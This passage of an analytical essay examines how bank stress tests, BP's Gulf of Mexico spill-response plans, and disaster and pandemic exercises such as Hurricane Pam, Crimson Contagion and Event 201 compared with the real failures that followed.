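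They had also improved the treatment of government bonds since 2010. Banks now had to set aside provisions for bonds in the banking book. For the lowest-rated governments, the EBA suggested a 36.15 percent chance of default and a loss of 40 percent if that happened:

0.3615 × 0.40 = 0.145

So a bank with €100 of such bonds had to count a loss of about €15. In March 2012, Greece's private creditors lost more than half the face value of their bonds.

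The EBA explained that its approach was "in line with the commitment" of the EU to prevent a member state from defaulting. If an EU agency had published a scenario in which Greece defaulted, investors might have taken it as a sign that the EU expected a default, and sold. The EBA therefore had a reason to leave out the scenario that worried investors most, regardless of how likely or harmful a default was.

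The EBA also argued that a Greek default would be manageable because most of the direct losses would fall on Greek banks, which Greece's rescue programme could support. Greek banks held 67 percent of the €98.2 billion of Greek government debt in the sample, while Belgian banks held only 4 percent. The EBA conceded that the indirect effects, such as lenders losing confidence in other banks, might be more significant. Dexia's collapse suggests that it should have given these effects more weight than the direct losses.

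### Banco Popular in 2016

By 2016 the EBA had dropped the pass mark. The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland among worst performers in stress tests* notes that the EBA avoided pass-fail terms, though investors and regulators typically looked for a capital ratio of at least 5.5 percent. Banco Popular ended the adverse scenario at 7.01 percent, so it would have passed by that standard, though saying that it did pass is slightly inaccurate.

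Banco Popular announced worse-than-expected quarterly results on 5 May 2017, and customers withdrew their money. On 6 June the ECB (2017) declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail, because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, sold it to Santander overnight for €1 (SRB, 2017).

The ECB later wrote that, on the evidence it had at the time, it could not have declared the bank failing on capital grounds. The main cause was again a run on the bank, and the 2016 test had measured only capital. A second weakness was the value of Banco Popular's assets, which included a large stock of bad property loans and repossessed buildings. The ECB mentions low coverage, meaning that the bank had set aside little money against its bad assets. A stress test starts from the values in a bank's accounts, so if a building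 is worth less than the accounts show, the results probably leave out that loss.

The EBA's test deserves more credit here than in the earlier cases. The ECB reports that Banco Popular's capital ratio fell more than any other Spanish bank's and third most in the sample, and that it took this into account when setting the bank's capital requirement. Readers who ranked banks by this fall, rather than checking them against the 5.5 percent line, would have had reason to worry about Banco Popular.

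### Counting the 2011 round

Three failures are little evidence about the other banks in the tests. The 2011 round is a good one to count in full because the EBA used a clear pass mark, and Agence Europe's *Barnier says stress tests are earnest and credible* lists the eight banks that missed it.

The result depends on what counts as a rescue. The table counts a bank as rescued if it received new public capital, was nationalised, or was forced by the authorities to restructure between the announcement and the end of 2013. It leaves out support the EBA had already included in its results, such as the Irish government's recapitalisation that summer.

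| | Later rescued | Not rescued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Above 5 percent | at least 19 | at most 63 | 82 |

The 19 banks are Dexia, Monte dei Paschi in Italy, SNS Reaal in the Netherlands, five in Spain, four in Greece, three in Portugal, two in Cyprus and two in Slovenia. The number is a minimum because it excludes support that German state governments gave to regional banks they owned, which is hard to classify.

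The scores had some predictive value. Seven of the eight banks that failed the test needed a rescue, or 88 percent, compared with about 23 percent of those that passed. But at least 19 of the 26 rescued banks had passed, so an investor who relied on the pass mark to identify troubled banks would have missed most of them.

Two things complicate the comparison. First, failing the test made intervention more likely, because the EBA told national supervisors to demand a recovery plan within three months from any bank below the mark. Second, banks had raised about €50 billion in the first four months of 2011, partly to prepare for the test, and without that money 20 would have failed it instead of eight. If the new capital later saved any of the 12 banks it had lifted above the mark, the table lists those successes of the test as ordinary passes.

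The one bank that failed and escaped a public rescue was Banco Pastor. Banco Popular bought it.

### What a pass was supposed to mean

Regulators can argue that a pass means a bank would keep a certain capital ratio in a particular scenario, and that the scenario used to test Dexia did not occur. CEBS wrote in 2010 that its results were "not forecasts of expected outcomes", and AIB repeated the warning in its own announcement. On this view, a bank's failure after a pass does not show that anyone made a mistake.

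This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but it is harder to accept from people who also used the results to reassure investors. CEBS wrote in the same document that the results could be considered "rather reassuring", though it warned against complacency and acknowledged that government support had helped. Matthew Elderfield, Ireland's financial regulator, said the test applied "a severe stress level", according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*. According to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010), the results were meant to show investors that banks did not need to raise more capital. Showing this requires a claim about the actual future, or at least about a wide range of possible ones.

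The EBA was more careful in 2011. It described getting every bank above 5 percent as "necessary but not sufficient", and it also asked banks just above the mark with large holdings of risky government debt to strengthen their capital. It published each bank's exposures in detail so that outsiders could try harsher assumptions. This was probably the most useful part of the exercise, since investors could calculate the effect of a Greek default, which the EBA would not do. But the extra demands applied only to banks close to 5 percent. Dexia scored too high to be covered, and a high score gave people less reason to ask what the scenario had left out.

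### Rising interest rates and Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that mainly served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. It had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, though people often list it among the banks that passed one. Rules adopted after Congress relaxed bank regulation in 2018 gave growing banks of its size a long transition period, so it would have faced its first test in 2024.

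Taking the test earlier might not have exposed the problem. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell. In its 2023 scenario, published a month before the failure, both fell sharply. Falling rates are a reasonable assumption for a deep recession, when central banks usually cut rates. But the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 4.5 percent between March 2022 and February 2023, and higher rates reduce the price of existing bonds.

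A hypothetical bank shows how large a problem such a test can miss. It has assets of 100, with 60 in government bonds and 40 in loans, and owes depositors 92, which leaves equity of 8. If the bonds have a risk weight of zero and the loans count in full, its capital ratio is 8 ÷ 40, or 20 percent.

In a recession scenario with falling rates, the bank loses 5 on its loans and earns 2. Its equity drops to 5 and its capital ratio to 12.5 percent, well above a pass mark of 5 percent. The bonds cause no losses, because their market price rises when rates fall.

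Now suppose that there is no recession and rates rise by 3 percentage points. The bonds have a duration of 6, which means that their price falls by about 6 percent for each point:

60 × 6 × 0.03 = 10.8

The loss is larger than the bank's equity of 8. If the bank classes the bonds as held to maturity, though, it can keep them in its accounts at 60, and its official ratio stays at 20 percent. This is defensible as long as the depositors stay, because the government will eventually repay the bonds in full. But if depositors withdraw money, the bank has to sell bonds at 82 percent of their book value. Once withdrawals reach about 36, roughly 40 percent of deposits, the losses on those sales have used up the bank's equity.

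This closely resembles what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. At the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it was holding to maturity, and about $16 billion of equity. Most of its deposits exceeded the limit for federal insurance, so its customers had good reason to leave quickly, and on 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion.

In a letter introducing its review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", because the bank's leaders had not managed basic interest-rate and liquidity risks. It also criticised its own supervisors, who did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew and did too little about the ones they found. *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (regreport.info, 2023) reports the review's conclusion that stricter requirements might not have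 prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. That seems right for the stress test in particular, since a test with falling rates would have given the bank's managers another reason to feel safe.

### Wider and narrower scenarios since 2025

After the failure, the Federal Reserve promised to reconsider its stress tests and liquidity rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reported. In 2024 the Fed tried out scenarios in which interest rates rose and banks had to pay much more for deposits. It published only combined results, which did not affect any bank's capital requirement.

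The test that does affect requirements has remained narrow. Its 2026 scenario set still contains a single severe recession, again with falling interest rates. The Federal Reserve has changed the severity from year to year, with commercial property prices falling 40 percent in 2024, 30 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026, but these changes do not test banks against a different kind of event.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve also proposed to publish its models in full and to invite comments on each year's scenarios before using them. Outsiders could then point out missing risks, but banks would also learn more about what the test penalises and could shift towards risks it does not cover. Which effect is larger will depend on whether the Federal Reserve accepts suggestions for new kinds of shock as readily as complaints about severity.

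European regulators have gone further in varying the scenario. The EBA built its 2025 test of 64 banks around geopolitical conflict and trade barriers. For 2026 the ECB planned a reverse stress test, which starts from the damage and works backwards. It asked 110 banks to find a geopolitical event that would lower their capital ratios by at least 3 percentage points, and to consider how the event would affect their funding. This is closer to the search for a cliff edge at French nuclear plants than to the tests that Dexia and AIB passed. A bank that has overlooked a weakness may overlook it again when it chooses the event, but it can no longer answer by showing that it would survive a recession designed by someone else.

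## Claiming the capacity to respond: worst-case spill plans before Deepwater Horizon

A bank that takes a stress test has to own the capital it reports. Before 2010, an oil company could file a spill plan with the US government and claim a capacity that nobody had ever seen at work. In June 2009 BP claimed that it could call on enough skimmers, vessels that collect floating oil, to recover 491,721 barrels a day in the Gulf of Mexico. (A barrel is 42 US gallons, or about 159 litres.)

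On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded about 50 miles off Louisiana while working on an exploration well for BP, killing eleven workers. The well, Macondo, lay under about 5,000 feet of water, and oil escaped from it for 87 days. In its written plans, BP had prepared for a much faster flow, but it misjudged how long a blowout could last, whether anyone could stop it at the seabed, and how much of the oil ships could collect.

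### One day's oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling. As MMS's *NTL 2006-G21* (2006), a notice to oil companies, explains, an operator could file one regional plan covering many facilities. The plan had to include a worst-case discharge. For a production platform, this was a sum:

worst-case discharge = oil in tanks and flowlines + oil lost from a broken pipeline + one day's flow from the most productive well in a blowout

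For an exploration well, the worst-case figure was just the daily flow. The operator also had to discuss how it would respond if the well flowed for 30 days, but did not have to multiply the daily figure by 30.

Journalists and campaigners later quoted several different worst cases for BP. The differences come from the sites and units. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) is the June 2009 revision of its plan for the whole Gulf, and BP's *Initial Exploration Plan* (2009) is the application to drill Macondo. Between them they contain five figures:

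| Figure | Site | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 barrels a day | Exploration well, Mississippi Canyon block 727 | Blowout, from the regional plan in force when BP applied to drill Macondo |
| 250,000 barrels a day | Exploration well, block 462 | Blowout, from the June 2009 revision |
| 177,400 barrels | Thunder Horse production platform, block 778 | Tanks, flowlines, pipeline and one day of a blowout |
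| 162,000 barrels a day | Macondo, block 252 | Blowout |
| 28,033 barrels | Pipeline within 10 miles of shore | Oil draining from a break |

The Thunder Horse figure has caused the most confusion. It totaled 177,400 barrels and included only a single day's flow of 141,000 barrels, plus 23,400 in tanks and flowlines and 13,000 from a pipeline. Thirty days of that flow would have been 4.2 million barrels. In *Another BP leak* (Denison, 2010), Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, took the figure as BP's estimate of the total leakage from a site far offshore. He compared it with government estimates that the Deepwater Horizon spill had already passed half a million barrels.

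The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Deepwater Horizon* puts the actual flow at 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day and the total at 4.9 million. BP's daily figure for Macondo was about three times that rate. In *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?*, the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility accused BP of wildly optimistic projections of the size of a spill, but BP had overestimated the daily rate.

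The total of 4.9 million barrels includes oil that BP captured at the well, and the regulator later estimated that 4.2 million barrels entered the water. In January 2015 a federal court settled on 3.19 million barrels as the basis for fines. Hart Energy's *LLOG eyes Macondo block well* rounds this to more than 3 million. The court's lower estimate makes BP's daily figure look even more cautious.

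If BP had multiplied its Macondo rate by 30 days, it would have got 4.86 million barrels, almost exactly the government's total. The match is a coincidence, because the rate was three times too high and 30 days is about a third of the spill's real duration. Still, it suggests that the rule already contained the numbers for a realistic spill but did not require operators to multiply them.

The length of the leak also affected where the oil went. In its plan, BP estimated a 21 percent chance that oil from the well in block 462 would reach Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana, within 30 days, and a 1 percent chance that it would reach each of several counties in Alabama and Florida. In 2010 oil fouled about 641 miles of shoreline, including 73 in Alabama and 88 in Florida. That oil came from a different block, so the comparison doesn't directly test the forecast. But a well that leaks for 87 days releases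 oil into many different winds and currents, which gives the oil more chances to reach distant beaches.

### How BP certified its capacity

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) approved BP's Macondo application on 6 April 2009. BP had written that it was "not required" to provide a blowout scenario, a spill plan for the site, a discussion of how it would respond, or a model of where the oil would go. It also stated that it had the "financial capability" to drill a relief well, which stops a blowout by meeting the original well underground so that crews can plug it.

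BP then certified that it could respond "to the maximum extent practicable" to a worst-case discharge. It reasoned that it could respond to the blowout of 300,000 barrels a day covered in the regional plan, and that Macondo's worst case was smaller, at 162,000. The certification was therefore only as reliable as the regional plan's claims about equipment. The phrase "maximum extent practicable," which comes from federal law, also makes such a promise very hard to break, since a company that recovers little oil can say that no more was practicable.

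The application also included an assessment of environmental effects. *The Deepwater Horizon* (2010), an Unredacted blog post published while the well was still leaking, highlighted the assessment's prediction that a spill would have "no significant adverse impacts" on beaches.

### From pump ratings to claimed recovery

The 491,721 barrels a day came from adding up skimmers. Under the federal formula, an operator multiplied each skimmer's rated throughput per hour by 24 and then by 20 percent. A machine rated at 1,000 barrels an hour counted as:

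1,000 × 24 × 0.20 = 4,800 barrels a day

BP called the sum its "derated" recovery rate. If it counted 20 percent of every machine's rating, the machines on its list had a combined rating of about 2.5 million barrels a day. Cutting the ratings by 80 percent did not make the estimate cautious, because a pump's rating has little bearing on how much oil the vessel meets.

Suppose that the same skimmer sweeps a path 20 metres wide at half a metre per second, about one knot, through oil a tenth of a millimetre thick:

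20 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.001 cubic metres per second

That is 86 cubic metres, or about 540 barrels, in 24 hours, even if the skimmer collects all the oil it meets. The formula gives nearly nine times that amount. In a slick one millimetre thick, the skimmer would meet about 5,400 barrels, and the formula would be roughly right. The 20 percent rule may therefore work tolerably for thick, fresh oil near its source but fail as the slick spreads.

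Storage was another limit. BP listed temporary storage for 299,066 barrels, which its skimmers would have filled in less than 15 hours at the claimed rate. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) makes this point and raises the question of where BP would have put the rest. Its criticism that BP gave a lower skimming capacity elsewhere in the plan, 339,207 barrels a day, is weaker because that figure belongs to the Thunder Horse scenario, and a plan can reasonably assign different vessels to different sites.

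BP also treated a deepwater blowout much like a spill on the surface. Using a model of a similar oil, it assumed that 95 percent would still be on the water after 12 hours. At Macondo the oil had to rise through nearly a mile of sea. BOEM cites a 2012 study which estimated that, by mass, about 41 percent of the escaping oil and gas reached the surface and about 36 percent stayed deep underwater, where skimmers can't collect oil. The rest was unaccounted for.

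More than 6,000 vessels and nearly 48,000 people took part in the response. They recovered 827,251 barrels of oily liquid, much of it water. Even if all of it had been oil, the average would have been about 9,500 barrels a day, less than 2 percent of the 491,721 that BP had claimed it could recover. Less oil than that flowed from the well each day, so it is fairer to compare recovery with the amount released. The federal government estimated that skimming removed about 3 percent of the oil. Burning removed another 265,450 barrels, or 5 percent, and equipment that BP improvised at the well captured about 17 percent.

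### Stopping the well

Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes a finding by the presidential commission's staff that, apart from a relief well, BP had "no available, tested technique to stop a deepwater blowout". Engineers had to develop and try other techniques while the oil was flowing. They lowered a steel dome over the leak and pumped heavy mud into the well, but neither stopped the oil. A cap stopped the flow on 15 July, and engineers used the relief well to seal the blown-out well permanently by 19 September, five months after the explosion.

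The Coast Guard had rehearsed an offshore blowout at least once, but not recently. It leads a national exercise for very large spills every few years, and the 2002 exercise, held in New Orleans, simulated a runaway well off Louisiana. The March 2010 exercise, about four weeks before the explosion, simulated a ship collision off Maine. Participants mostly practise command and coordination, which can't show whether a cap will seal a well a mile underwater. In 2010, the industry still had no tested cap for such a well.

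### What the regulator checked

In its final report, *Deep Water* (2011), the commission found that MMS had approved BP's regional plan without additional analysis. BP had copied part of the plan's wildlife section from government websites without checking whether it applied to the Gulf, so the list of sensitive species included sea lions and walruses. PEER found that a web address the plan gave for an equipment supplier led to a Japanese shopping site.

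The spill plan's mention of walruses became famous, but it did not affect how much oil BP could recover. The errors in BP's application for Macondo are more revealing. It gave the distance to the nearest shore as 48 miles on one page, 49 on another and 190 on a third, and elsewhere said the work was within ten miles of the coast. A reviewer who had read the application closely would have asked which distance was right, and might then have asked how much oil the skimmers could recover.

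ExxonMobil had the same problem as BP. Its *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) came from the same contractor, The Response Group, and its quick guide opens with the same sentence as BP's except for the company's name. A common template is sensible for telephone lists and forms, but one untested assumption can end up in every company's plan, much as happened when France's flood rule left out waves.

MMS had little capacity of its own. According to the commission's staff, it had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's efforts to stop the flow. The commission concluded that the disaster was foreseeable and preventable, and that neither industry nor government was ready to contain a deepwater blowout, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. It is easier to show that they were unprepared than that the disaster was foreseeable, because anyone could have asked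 to see the equipment work before April 2010.

### Fantasy documents

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, had described plans of this kind a decade earlier. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he studied plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, for surviving a nuclear war, and for cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska. He called them "fantasy documents". Organisations produce them, he argues, when they have to promise control over something nobody knows how to control. They often treat the unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. The planners may sincerely believe what they write, but the plans are fantasies because no experience supports their central claims, and their main effect is to reassure people.

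This fits BP's recovery figure very well. BP added up the ratings of machines that work on small surface spills and presented the total as its capacity to respond to a deepwater blowout. It fits other parts of the plan less well, because the contracts with spill-response companies and many of the boats were real.

Clarke's emphasis on reassurance only partly fits this case. A company that only wanted to calm people would hardly have published a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day. The reassurance came from the larger response capacity listed beside it, which BP calculated with a federal formula. If hardly anyone read the plan, its main use was to obtain a permit. Meeting permit requirements probably explains the plan as much as persuasion does, and a regulator can change those requirements.

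### What operators have to show now

MMS changed the calculation in June 2010. Operators now have to estimate a blowout's total volume and duration as well as its daily rate. They must also discuss how soon a rig could drill a relief well and whether the hole might collapse and seal itself. Hart Energy reports that when LLOG, another oil company, planned a new well into the Macondo block, it estimated a worst case of 2.23 million barrels over 109 days. That is only about 20,000 barrels a day, but the company had to plan for more than three times the 30 days in the old rule.

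The Interior Department then replaced MMS. BOEM took over exploration plans, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety and spill response. Deepwater operators must now have access to equipment for capping a well and collecting oil at the seabed, a requirement that BSEE wrote into its well-control rule in 2016. This addresses the largest gap in BP's plan. Companies can also test a cap in deep water before they need it, but they can't test skimmers at the scale of a million-barrel spill.

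BSEE also commissioned a study of the worst cases in operators' plans. *Worst Case Discharge Analysis* (Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) found rates of up to 476,000 barrels a day in the Gulf. The average for the sites sampled in the central Gulf was 59,690 barrels a day, within the range of the actual flow from Macondo. By the industry's own estimates, Deepwater Horizon's daily flow was typical of a worst case.

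The researchers modelled six Gulf blowouts that each flowed until a relief well was complete, 37 to 182 days later. The largest released 449,000 barrels a day for 182 days, or 81.7 million barrels, nearly 17 times the government's total for Macondo. These figures are not a forecast, because the researchers deliberately left out capping and all other countermeasures, and most real blowouts are small. They do show how much a spill's total volume depends on its duration as well as its daily rate. For a well off California, the researchers assumed 170 days of flow because there was no suitable rig on the West Coast.

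A peer review of the study finished in January 2017, but the study did not lead to new rules. According to BSEE, operators must still identify the resources to respond to a worst-case discharge "to the maximum extent practicable". The 20 percent formula for skimmers also remained in place after the disaster. BSEE has developed a calculator that accounts for a vessel's speed, sweep width and storage, and it would be a better basis for an operator's claimed capacity to respond.

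Applicants still compare a new project's worst case with the one in their regional plan, as BP did for Macondo. BP's *Supplemental Development Operations Coordination Document* (2026), for a project in Mississippi Canyon block 522, has a section titled "Worst-Case Scenario Determination", the same title as the 2009 comparison. BP revised it in February 2026 to add a missing discharge table, presumably after a reviewer noticed the omission.

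## Acting on the findings: Hurricane Pam and the coronavirus rehearsals

A year before Hurricane Katrina, emergency officials in Louisiana worked through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam and saw that they would need to move huge numbers of people out of a flooded New Orleans. They knew more about their weak point than BP, which filed its spill plan without finding out how little oil its skimmers could collect. But they still had not arranged buses when Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands along the Gulf Coast went without basic essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

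### The storm on paper

Louisiana's planners had wanted a plan for a hurricane striking New Orleans since Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city in 1998. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report, they asked FEMA for money in August 2000 and got no response. FEMA approved funds in March 2004, but the planners had to spend them by the end of September. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but this group had six weeks to prepare, so they designed an exercise to produce the plan.

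More than 300 officials met in Baton Rouge from 16 to 23 July 2004. The contractor, IEM, gave them a strong Category 3 hurricane that moved slowly, because a slow storm pushes up a higher surge. IEM's president, Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, her testimony to the Senate, compared its projections with what Katrina did:

| | Hurricane Pam | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
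| Water in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | Water flows over them | They break |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People displaced | 1.1 million in Louisiana | 1 million on the Gulf Coast |
| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80 to 90% |
| Deaths | 61,290 | 1,100 in Louisiana by January 2006, with over 3,000 missing |

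Most of these projections were remarkably close, but the death toll was far too high. Beriwal puts this down to the evacuation. Her figures allow a rough check. If 36 percent of the region's 1.9 million residents and tourists had left, about 1.2 million would have stayed, and 61,290 deaths would be 5 percent of them. With 80 to 90 percent gone, the same death rate gives:

190,000 to 380,000 people × 0.05 = 9,500 to 19,000 deaths

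The evacuation could account for most of the difference between the projected and actual death tolls, but the actual toll was still several times lower than the evacuation alone would explain. Katrina moved faster than Pam, and IEM may have assumed too high a death rate.

In April 2004 FEMA decided that the proposal for the Hurricane Pam exercise cost too much, and state officials cut six topics, including evacuation before landfall. FEMA's witnesses told the Senate that other plans already dealt with evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath. Focusing on the aftermath was a reasonable way to spend a small budget, and most people did get out in 2005. But a 2002 FEMA study had found that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. They would need buses before or after the storm, probably the same buses and drivers, so it made little sense to plan transport for the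 aftermath without also planning the evacuation.

The officials also assumed that some of the capacity they needed would be available. The draft plan's chapter on search and rescue said that the federal transport function "will provide transportation of rescued victims", but did not explain how. On the last day of the exercise, FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) announced that the search and rescue group had developed a transport plan for stranded residents. A year later, participants in a follow-up workshop judged that planning for the buses and passengers was "less than 10% done".

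### What the drafts changed

Officials did use parts of the unfinished plan. Rescuers followed its "lily pad" method, in which boats and helicopters drop people on the nearest high ground and go back for more, while others take the survivors on to medical centres. Staff set up two of the three centres that the planners had proposed, and almost 100,000 people passed through two sites working in this way. But many survivors waited for days on the high ground without food or water because no vehicles came to collect them, a stage the planning had not reached.

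Other ideas in the plan went unused. It proposed that federal agencies send help before the state asked for it. CBS News reported this while White House officials were blaming Louisiana for not giving FEMA full control. Early on 28 August, the day before landfall, night staff at the federal coordination centre searched the plan and found tasks for federal agencies that nobody had started.

Beriwal thinks Pam saved lives. She argues that officials must have had the exercise's death toll in mind when they urged people to leave, though she also credits accurate forecasts and heavy media coverage. Her company ran the exercise, and she does not compare what officials did with what they would have done without it. Her claim is plausible for the rescue methods, which the participants had worked out themselves, but weaker for the evacuation, which they had not rehearsed.

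### Four steps from a finding to a change

For a finding to change anything, someone must be responsible for it, have the money to act, and have a date by which to finish the work. Another test must then show whether the work was enough. The bus problem in New Orleans met none of these four conditions.

The July 2005 workshop called for local, state and federal government to have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall, but none of them followed through. The city had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, told reporters that he assumed the Pam report had gone to the Department of Homeland Security but was "almost sure" it had not reached the White House (Sun Journal (2005)). In November 2003, however, the White House's deputy national security adviser had gone to New Orleans for a detailed briefing on the danger.

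A lack of funds delayed even small steps. FEMA postponed a session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1 percent of what it eventually committed to the project. In *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate committee faults Louisiana for not giving more thought to filling such funding gaps itself. A state official had promised in July 2004 to polish the plans within 60 days, but IEM delivered a draft of the transport plan on 27 August 2005, two days before landfall. Nobody had trained with the plan or tested it, and the participants never reached several of the topics they had put off, including communications, security and command.

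The years lost before the exercise did more damage than the delays after it. Beriwal defends those later delays by saying that planning, training and testing normally take two and a half to four and a half years. On that schedule, work that began in July 2004 could not have been finished before 2007. If FEMA had paid when Louisiana first asked, in August 2000, even the slowest schedule would have ended in early 2005.

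### Germany's modified SARS virus

British planners had no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic, but German planners wrote one in 2012. The federal government's report to parliament, *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (Bundesregierung, 2013), describes an imaginary virus called Modi-SARS that passes from wild animals to people at markets in South-East Asia. Ten infected travellers bring it to Germany. Two of them, an exhibitor at a trade fair and a student returning from China, meet many people and cause much of the early spread. The authorities act quickly but cannot stop the virus, because so little time passes between one infection and the next.

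The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, led the work. Its staff assumed that the virus would kill 10 percent of those who fell ill and that no vaccine would arrive for three years. In their model, the first wave peaked after some 300 days with about 6 million people ill, two weaker waves followed, and at least 7.5 million people died in total. The planners expected such an event once in 100 to 1,000 years. COVID-19 killed fewer than 200,000 people in Germany, so this scenario's death toll was too high, whereas the British figure of 200 deaths was too low.

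The planners got some important details right. They expected that hospitals would have to choose whom to treat and that manufacturers would run short of masks, gloves and disinfectant. In their scenario, people became infectious with their first symptoms, so isolating the sick would have only a limited effect. COVID-19 was even harder to contain this way, since people could pass it on before they felt ill. But the planners made the scenario easier for everyone except the hospitals by assuming that the authorities would carry out existing plans quickly and effectively, and that essential services would keep their key staff.

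The report treated the analysis as a job for experts and stated that a separate, political decision about which risks to accept must follow. Under its "risk owner principle", the agency with the relevant expertise led each analysis, but the principle did not make any agency responsible for the masks.

In 2020 members of the Left Party asked what had happened after the report. The German government replied in July that parliament's interior committee had put the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and dealt with it once, on 17 June. The government said that preparing for pandemics was mainly up to the sixteen states, and that it did not know what any of them had done with the report. When the members asked about stockpiles of protective equipment, it referred them to the same answer and added that the report had been public and that industry could have used it to prepare.

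Some of this defence is fair. The federal government had sent the scenario to the states through their infection-control working group, and it could not order them to act on it. It had also helped to revise the national influenza plan in 2017, and by July 2020 German hospitals had avoided the mass triage in the scenario, with 37 percent of intensive-care beds free. But even without the power to give orders, the federal government could have asked the sixteen states what they had done.

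The only clear change the government could name was a law of April 2017 that lets the agriculture ministry control food supplies in a crisis. The government had used the report's findings on the food industry, along with other research, in that law. For food, the federal government had a ministry in charge and a bill to put the findings into. It had neither for protective equipment, which ran short in 2020. Writing the missing scenario therefore helps less than the British case might suggest, at least where nobody has to respond to it.

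### Crimson Contagion and Event 201

Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises run by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Slides from the City of Chicago (2019) list two tabletop exercises and a seminar, leading up to a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. The disease was H7N9, a bird influenza that had acquired the ability to spread steadily between people. IEM's *Pandemic Data for HHS’s Crimson Contagion Exercise* describes it as the largest functional exercise HHS had ever held. (IEM, the contractor for Hurricane Pam, supplied the imaginary case data.)

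In the scenario, the outbreak began in China and reached Chicago. By the time the players took over, officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the draft report also gave figures of 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 deaths. Knowledge (XXG) also lists the main findings: the federal government did not have enough money for a severe pandemic, participants were unsure which agency did what, and HHS struggled to give hospitals accurate information.

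HHS completed a draft report in October 2019. It finished the final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), in January 2020, the month doctors identified the first American case of COVID-19. HuffPost, relaying an investigation by The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. Given the timing, this criticism of the exercise's organisers is harsh. The final report's findings begin with legal authorities and funding, and HHS could not settle either without Congress. But agreeing on which agency leads requires no new law, and five months was long enough to try.

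The exercise may have had more effect on its participants. They included dozens of staff from Connecticut's health department, many of whom were leading the state's response by March 2020, according to Government Technology. It is unknown whether they did better because of the exercise.

Event 201 had a scenario closer to the COVID-19 pandemic, but even less connection to anyone who could act on its findings. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held the tabletop exercise in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen senior figures from business, government and public health discussed a fictional new coronavirus that spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in eighteen months. The designers based the virus on SARS but assumed that people with mild symptoms could spread it and that there would be no vaccine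 in the first year.

The organisers published seven recommendations for governments and companies, such as larger international stockpiles and plans to keep travel and trade going in a severe pandemic. A few months later, many governments restricted travel instead. The event was a way to get influential people to pay attention to pandemics, though the outbreak did this far more effectively ten weeks later. None of the three hosts could order a government to act or set it a deadline, and it is difficult to trace any decision in early 2020 to the event.

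### South Korea's December drill

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen infectious disease experts at the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a tabletop exercise. In the scenario, a South Korean family came home from China with pneumonia of unknown cause and infected colleagues and medical staff. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the experts had worked out a procedure for identifying an unknown virus and testing for it, and that the agency used it when the first suspected patient appeared on 20 January. Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the drill, called the scenario's similarity to the real outbreak blind luck but said the preparation had saved a lot of time.

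This drill took place two months after Event 201, so lack of time cannot fully explain why the other exercises changed so little. The Korean experts had picked a problem they could solve themselves, since writing a laboratory procedure required no new budget or consent from another agency. Their work was tested again within five weeks, when the first patient appeared.

South Korea's success in 2020, however, owed more to the MERS outbreak of 2015, which killed 38 people, than to the drill. After that outbreak, the country changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first commercial kit on 4 February 2020. Scientists in Berlin had also designed a working test by the middle of January without the drill. The drill probably gained the agency some valuable days.

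### Do exercises improve real responses?

Most of the praise for these exercises comes from people who ran them or took part. Beriwal reports that a federal official "guessed" responders had used almost 75 percent of the Pam plan to some degree, and Lee was judging his own drill. They may well be right, but people who have spent a week on an exercise have a motive to think it was worthwhile.

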